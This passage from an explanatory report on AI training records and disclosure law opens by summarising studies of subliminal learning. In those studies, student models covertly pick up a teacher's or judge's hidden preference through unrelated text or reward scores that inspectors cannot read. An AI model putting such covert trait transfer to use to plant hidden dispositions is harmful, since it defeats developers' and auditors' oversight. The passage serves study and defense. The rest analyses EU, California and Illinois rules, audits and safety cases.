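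Nief and colleagues doubt that this is a reliable way to pass on traits. The effect was strongest at an intermediate LoRA rank, which varied by animal, and disappeared when they trained all the weights. They found no effect for dolphins, or with Meta's Llama 3.1. The effect also depended heavily on the system prompt. The student that mentioned wolves in 50.4 percent of its answers did so in 12.9 percent when they removed the default prompt it had seen in training. This is another reason for a company to commit to its system prompt as well as its weights, since the result of a safety test under one prompt may not hold under another.

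Cloud and colleagues found the effect most reliably in OpenAI's models. OpenAI does not publish how its fine-tuning service works, so it is unclear whether those results also depended on LoRA.

Other studies extend the finding beyond numbers. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) tested teachers that faithfully paraphrased ordinary text. The students' preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 percentage points when the text was unrelated to dolphins, and by 18.1 points when it contradicted the preference. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) followed traits through several generations of models, each trained on the output of the one before. Traits that reached the first student faded only slowly in later generations. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students can also pick up traits that merely resemble the teacher's.

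Reinforcement learning may leave an inspector even less to read. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the student trained only on its own answers, which a judge model scored. The student still picked up the judge's hidden preference. This happens if the judge tends to give higher scores to answers that would become more likely if the student held that preference more strongly. The transcript of such a run would contain only the student's text and the scores. The researchers detected no transfer from judges that had the same preference but were built from other data or on another model.

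The known cases mostly involve two copies of the same model, and results across different models are mixed. So far, this gives little reason to think that Inkling took on hidden traits from Kimi, or that Solar Open did from its pretraining text. The risk is higher when a developer fine-tunes a model on answers from another version of it. Upstage did something like this when it added answers from preliminary reinforcement-learning runs to Solar Open's fine-tuning data, although nothing suggests that this caused a problem.

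The available defenses are limited. In inoculation prompting, for example, the developer adds the instruction that produces the trait to the training examples, which makes the student less likely to show the trait when the instruction is absent. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) points out that this requires the developer to know the trait beforehand. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* suggests recording which model generated each dataset and testing that model directly.

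### Finding the cause after a failure

A log cannot prove a model safe, but it can help engineers find out why something went wrong. Marin's engineers traced a poor math score to leaked test questions in a cached file. Upstage traced unstable gradient norms in Solar Open's training to an operation that processed too many tokens at once. After the engineers limited the number of tokens, the problem went away and training ran 5.8 percent faster.

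If a released model behaved badly, investigators could use its training record to find the segment in which the behavior first appeared, halving the run repeatedly as in a replay dispute. With 360 checkpoints, this would take about nine tests, provided that the behavior persisted once it appeared. They could then rerun that segment without the suspicious data to see whether the behavior still developed.

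In the two real examples, the faults showed up in numbers the engineers were already watching, but a hidden preference might go unnoticed until users complained. The generation records would then be more useful than the text itself, because investigators could query the models that wrote it.

| Claim | What a true record shows | What else is needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The developer trained all the weights itself | A start from random initialization and a continuous path to the final weights | The same record for every component |
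| The design is original | Which architecture the developer trained | Design documents, early experiments and a comparison with published models |
| The model does not depend on another company's model | Which text the model trained on, if the record includes the data | Generation records for synthetic data; account records from the suspected source |
| The developer was allowed to use the data | Which files it used | Licenses, purchase records, user consent and sometimes a court's decision |
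| The developer did no other relevant training | The declared runs | GPU accounts and chip snapshots for large runs; a signed list for small ones |
| Users get the logged model | A hash of the final weights | Signed reports from the servers; records of later fine-tuning and of the system prompt |
| The model is safe | Loss curves and benchmark scores | Safety tests of the model as users get it, tests of the models that generated its data, and monitoring after release |

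## Which laws require training records, and who gets to see them?

The main AI laws of the European Union, California and Illinois require descriptions of the training data, summaries of risk assessments and, in Illinois from 2028, a yearly audit. None of them requires developers to keep or publish a complete training log. The EU's authorities are entitled to see the most, because they can request technical documentation that the public does not get.

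### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act regulates "general-purpose AI models", which are essentially foundation models. Article 53(1)(a) requires a developer to keep up-to-date technical documentation of the model, "including its training and testing process" (text reproduced by Better Regulation, a legal reference service). On request, the developer must give this documentation to a national authority or to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

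Annex XI of the Act sets the minimum contents. *Obligations on GPAI providers*, a summary by the law firm Taylor Wessing, lists the model's intended tasks, release date, architecture and number of parameters. The annex also covers the training methods and main design choices, the origin and cleaning of the data, the computation in FLOP, the training time and the energy used. Upstage could write most of this from its technical report on Solar Open. An official could then check whether the parameter count, token count and computation are consistent, but would not see the loss at any step, the restarts or any checkpoints.

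In a particular case, Article 91 lets the Commission request any additional information it needs to assess compliance. This could include part of a training log if the developer still has it.

Developers of free and open-source models do not have to write the technical documentation unless their model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes this risk when training uses more than 10²⁵ FLOP, about seven times the computation in Solar Open's main run.

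Open-source developers do have to publish a summary of the training content, under Article 53(1)(d). The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides the template. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes it as a six-page Word file. A developer fills in general information about the model, then lists public and private datasets, scraped websites, user data and synthetic data. The last part covers copyright opt-outs and the removal of illegal content. The summary is supposed to help copyright holders and others enforce their rights, so it has to be comprehensive but not technically detailed.

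Both duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Developers of older models have until August 2027 to publish their summaries. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### California's two laws

California's AB 2013 is only about data. Since 1 January 2026, a developer that offers Californians a generative AI system released in 2022 or later has had to post documentation of its training data on its own website. AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024), an unofficial copy of the text in a database of AI laws, lists twelve items. They include:

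- the sources or owners of the datasets
- the number of data points, for which a range is enough
- whether the data includes copyrighted material or personal information
- whether the developer bought or licensed the data
- when the data was collected and when the developer first used it
- whether the developer used synthetic data.

Of these items, the date of first use is the closest to an entry in a training log. For Solar Open, it would show when a dataset entered development, but not which documents passed Upstage's filters or when the model was trained on them. A developer can answer yes to the question about synthetic data without naming the model that generated the text. A 2025 maintenance law re-enacted the section with the same twelve items (AGORA, *California AB-1170, SEC. 35 (Generative AI Training Data Documentation 2025)*, 2025).

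AB 2013 requires a "high-level summary" but, according to Crowell's *California's AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* (2025), does not define "high-level" or include a compliance mechanism. The law also sets no penalty. In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) expect the state to rely on its general Unfair Competition Law, which allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation.

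The other law, SB 53, is about catastrophic risk. It was signed on 29 September 2025 (Morrison Foerster, *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation*, 2025) and took effect at the start of 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but most of its duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025).

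These large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. With each new model they must publish a transparency report that summarizes the risk assessments and how much outside evaluators were involved. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from their internal use of frontier models, normally every three months. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, including for a materially false statement about catastrophic risk.

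None of this is a training record, but the state may need one to find out which models the law covers. The threshold counts compute from the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other major changes. If Solar Open 2's total included the pretraining of Solar Open 100B, it would be about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP plus post-training, or about one-fortieth of the threshold. For a model close to the threshold, a regulator would have to add up several runs. SB 53 does not require developers to prove their totals, but it does require the state's Department of Technology to recommend changes to the definitions, starting by January 2027. In doing so, the department must consider whether outsiders can verify who is covered.

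### The audit in Illinois

Illinois' *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) takes much of its text from SB 53 and adds a yearly audit. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audit as a move from documents that developers write about themselves to independent verification. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) says no other state requires such an audit. It dates the governor's signature to 6 July 2026, while Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives 7 July.

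The audit requirement begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first counts as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment cannot depend on the audit's result.

The developer must give the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published. But the developer can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. An auditor who wanted to replay part of the training would therefore probably have to justify the replay and run it on the developer's machines.

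That may be difficult, because the auditor's job is to report whether the developer has substantially complied with the act's rules on frameworks, reports and truthful statements, not to check that a training log is genuine. An auditor might still need part of the log, for example to establish that the developer ran its risk tests on the model it later released. If the developer said the log was unnecessary, the act provides no special procedure for settling the disagreement.

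Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. DLA Piper (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted report. The legislators seem to have expected the state to obtain unredacted copies sometimes, since they exempted any it holds from freedom-of-information requests. A developer that skips the audit risks a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

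| Law | What the developer provides | Recipient | Maximum sanction | Start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, Article 53(1)(a) | Technical documentation, including the training process | AI Office and national authorities, on request | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 53(1)(d) | Summary of training content | The public | Same | Same; older models by August 2027 |
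| California AB 2013 | Twelve items about training data | The public | None in the text; $2,500 per violation under another law | January 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Risk framework and transparency reports; summaries of internal-use risks | The public; Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Documents like those under SB 53, plus a yearly audit | The public and the state; the auditor sees unredacted material | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | January 2027; framework and audit from January 2028 |

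### How far this is from a full log

The EU's technical documentation comes closest to a training record, but the developer writes it about its own training. None of the five duties requires the developer to hand over step-by-step losses, the order of the data, random seeds or checkpoints. None requires the developer to deposit hashes during training either, so an official who later received a log could not tell whether somebody had rewritten it.

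The rules on keeping documents have the same limitation. In California and Illinois, a developer that redacts a published document must keep the original passages for five years. In Illinois it must also keep the unredacted audit report for as long as the model is in use, plus five years. A developer could follow these rules and still delete every intermediate checkpoint on the day of release, which would make a replay impossible.

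South Korea's demand for intermediate checkpoints went further than any of these laws, but it applied only to the five teams in the government's project.

### How well developers comply

Blankvoort and colleagues searched for every training data summary published under the EU's requirement by 12 January 2026, more than five months after it took effect, and found only five. They assessed the summaries with 242 questions about qualities such as clarity, completeness and accessibility. In *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026), they report that four of the five passed. The summary for the Swiss model Apertus got top marks, and the one for Microsoft's Phi failed.

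They found no summary from OpenAI, Google or xAI. The effort required is a poor excuse, since small research teams had written good summaries. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) quotes what some large developers published instead. OpenAI released GPT-5 five days after the duty took effect, with one sentence about its training data. Google published a short paragraph for Gemini 3, and the French company Mistral did the same for Mistral 3. All three companies had signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, in which they acknowledged the duty to publish a summary.

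Open Future suspects that the companies were waiting for each other to go first while the Commission could not yet fine them. Both counts date from before August 2026, so they show how developers behaved without the threat of fines. If the count improves in 2027, that would suggest that the fines matter more than the template.

Compliance with AB 2013 has been wider, but the disclosures give little detail. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all posted documentation. Shen and colleagues found Anthropic's the most detailed, while Google used one brief statement for all its generative AI services, from advertising to Gemini. They judged that none of the three companies' documentation was specific enough to guarantee protection of copyright or personal data.

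The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14. The index covers much more than training, and a high score means that a company answered the questions, whether or not anyone checked the answers.

### Three gaps in disclosure policy

Shen and colleagues describe three gaps that explain why rules like these tend to disappoint: the specification gap, the enforcement gap and the impact gap. Their paper is about training data, but the argument applies to training logs too.

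The specification gap is the difference between what a policy aims to achieve and the information it requires. Suppose a novelist wants to know whether a company trained a model on her book. AB 2013 entitles her to learn whether the datasets include copyrighted material, and Google says they may. She needs a way to submit the book and get a yes or no. Shen and colleagues call this membership access and found no current policy that requires it. An auditor judging whether a dataset represents the population fairly would need a large random sample or the whole dataset, and no policy requires that either.

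Lobbying caused part of this gap in AB 2013. The original bill required "a description" of the datasets. After industry groups objected, legislators changed this to "a high-level summary" and allowed ranges in place of exact numbers.

A law on training logs could just as easily require the wrong records. To find out whether a model began from random weights, a legislature might require loss curves when it needs a checkpoint from step 0 and a hash deposited at the time. Data summaries can also be the wrong evidence for a policy about bias. Shen and colleagues note that a developer can correct for a skewed dataset by giving some examples extra weight during training, which would appear in a log of the settings but not in a list of datasets.

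The enforcement gap concerns whether companies disclose what they are required to and whether their disclosures are true. Shen and colleagues illustrate it with American food labels, which people often cite as a model for AI disclosure. When the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tested random samples in 1994, 48 percent of the products had labels that misstated their vitamin A and C content. The agencies later stopped checking labels by random sampling, and between 1998 and 2008 the FDA won only two court injunctions over misleading labels.

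A laboratory can check the vitamin claims on a carton of juice by testing the juice, but a regulator with access only to a finished model can rarely confirm how many documents it was trained on or whether people consented. Shen and colleagues conclude that lawmakers should avoid requiring disclosures that nobody can verify, unless they also set up the means to verify them. Replay, the data-order test and early hashes would provide some of those means, but only if the law gave someone access to the files.

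The impact gap is that even complete and true information may not change what companies do. Most people will not read a long technical disclosure. Those who do may have no better product to switch to, since large developers all train on much of the public internet. Companies can also respond in unhelpful ways. After the United States required food producers to declare sesame, some added it to their products because declaring it was less risky than trying to keep it out. An AI developer could similarly declare that its data may contain everything.

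Shen and colleagues therefore recommend writing disclosures for intermediaries such as journalists, academics and nonprofits. The Upstage dispute supports this, because a few engineers corrected the claim and newspapers explained their findings to the public.

### Trade secrets, security and lawsuits

Developers mainly object that disclosure destroys trade secrets. In its federal lawsuit against AB 2013, xAI calls the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" that helps competitors and does little for consumers. It argues that the law takes xAI's property in violation of the Fifth Amendment and compels speech in violation of the First. It also claims that terms such as "high-level" and "data point" are unconstitutionally vague, according to the wiki article *California Assembly Bill 2013 (2024)*.

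The same article cites commentators at the Institute for Law & AI, who think the trade-secret claim is weaker because OpenAI and Anthropic complied. That is a fair point about the law as companies now interpret it, but OpenAI's statement was so general that it could hardly have revealed a secret. Its compliance is therefore little evidence of how much a detailed disclosure would harm a company. Open Future makes a stronger argument about the EU's template, which asks developers for the most heavily scraped 10 percent of web domains. It expects developers' lists to be almost identical, because all the large developers collect nearly everything publicly available.

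The objection is much stronger against publishing a full log, because a company cannot make its settings and failed experiments secret again once they are public. A law could reduce the damage by requiring publication only after a delay. Two years after release, most of the settings would probably interest researchers more than rivals.

Developers also object to disclosure on security grounds. California and Illinois let them redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, provided they describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow. Security is a good reason to withhold checkpoints from late in training, which are nearly as useful to a thief as the finished model, and machine logs, which may help an attacker get into the cluster. A loss curve contains no weights and is of no obvious use to an attacker, so security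 is a poor reason to withhold it.

The risk of lawsuits may be the main practical reason developers disclose little. Shen and colleagues point out that a developer that fully complies with AB 2013 increases its risk of being sued over copyright or privacy. Because the maximum penalty is $2,500 per violation and a copyright claim can be far larger, a company may rationally choose to say as little as possible, so a small fine will not produce candid answers. For copyright holders, the same risk is a reason to require more disclosure, since the law exists partly to expose such claims.

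Courts can also force developers to show their data. Shen and colleagues cite a case against OpenAI in which a federal court allowed data owners to inspect the training data. A copyright holder may see more through a lawsuit than through the disclosure laws, but must first pay lawyers and persuade a judge.

### The public, an auditor or the state?

A major advantage of open publication is that nobody has to choose the right inspector in advance. Nobody had appointed the people who found the flaw in Ko's statistic. Publication also works even if a government loses interest or an auditor is too friendly with the developer. It suits developers such as Ai2 and Marin, which publish their records voluntarily. But if a company sells access to its model, a law requiring it to publish full checkpoints would in effect make it give the model away.

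Confidential access avoids that, and an appointed auditor can have the time and equipment that a volunteer lacks. It is also harder for a developer to use redactions to hide problems, because the auditor has read the original. The weakness in Illinois is that the developer hires the auditor. It cannot pay more for a favorable report, but it can hire a different firm the next year, which gives auditors an incentive to be lenient. A state could remove that incentive by assigning auditors itself and charging developers a fee.

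The state can demand files, compare developers with one another and impose penalties, which the public and auditors cannot do. But it often lacks the expertise to use these powers. Shen and colleagues say government agencies have few if any AI experts. A government archive of checkpoints from several leading developers would also be a very attractive target for hackers. The EU requests documents when it needs them, which is safer than collecting everything but works only if the developer has kept the right files.

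A sensible law would probably give the public, auditors and the state different levels of access. The developer could publish the hashes of its log and checkpoints, the loss curve and the data summary, but keep the files themselves. An auditor could replay samples on the developer's premises or in a neutral cluster. The state would receive the auditor's full findings and could demand the underlying files if the auditor reported a problem. Anyone could later check that the auditor had examined the same record the developer committed to.

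The extra cost would be modest for a large frontier developer, whose revenue is above $500 million a year. Even storing a hundred times as much data as 360 full checkpoints of Solar Open would cost only about $12 million a year.

Independent audits may spread beyond Illinois. DLA Piper mentions a discussion draft of a federal bill, the "Great American AI Act", as one place where they are being considered. Illinois would let a developer follow a federal law instead of its own if the federal audit and reporting requirements were at least equivalent. Congress could still override the Illinois law with weaker requirements.

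### Embedded evaluators and safety cases

Two proposals from September 2026 would bring outsiders in earlier. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a developer. Sam Altman, who leads OpenAI, pledged that his company would do the same.

Unlike a yearly auditor, an embedded evaluator could receive hashes while a run was still in progress, ask for extra checkpoints before the developer deleted them, and notice side experiments that never reach the final report. This depends on the access the company grants. The pledges are voluntary, and the Illinois act would not make them binding, because a developer can satisfy it with one audit a year.

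OpenAI also proposed that developers make a safety case before frontier training continues. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. The proposal would fill a gap in the American laws. SB 53 and SB 315 require a developer to explain in its framework how it reviews risks before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company, but neither law requires a review during training.

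Such a review would need some of the same records as an audit. If a developer argued that its half-trained model was too weak to be dangerous, a reviewer would want to know which checkpoint the developer had tested, whether training had stopped afterwards, and how much the model's abilities had grown since the previous review. A dated log and hashed checkpoints could establish the first two. Measuring the growth in abilities would require new tests of both that checkpoint and the one from the previous review, and the reviewer would still have to judge how much further training was likely to change the model. The proposal would also have to specify who makes that judgment, because a developer that approves its own safety case can always decide to continue training.
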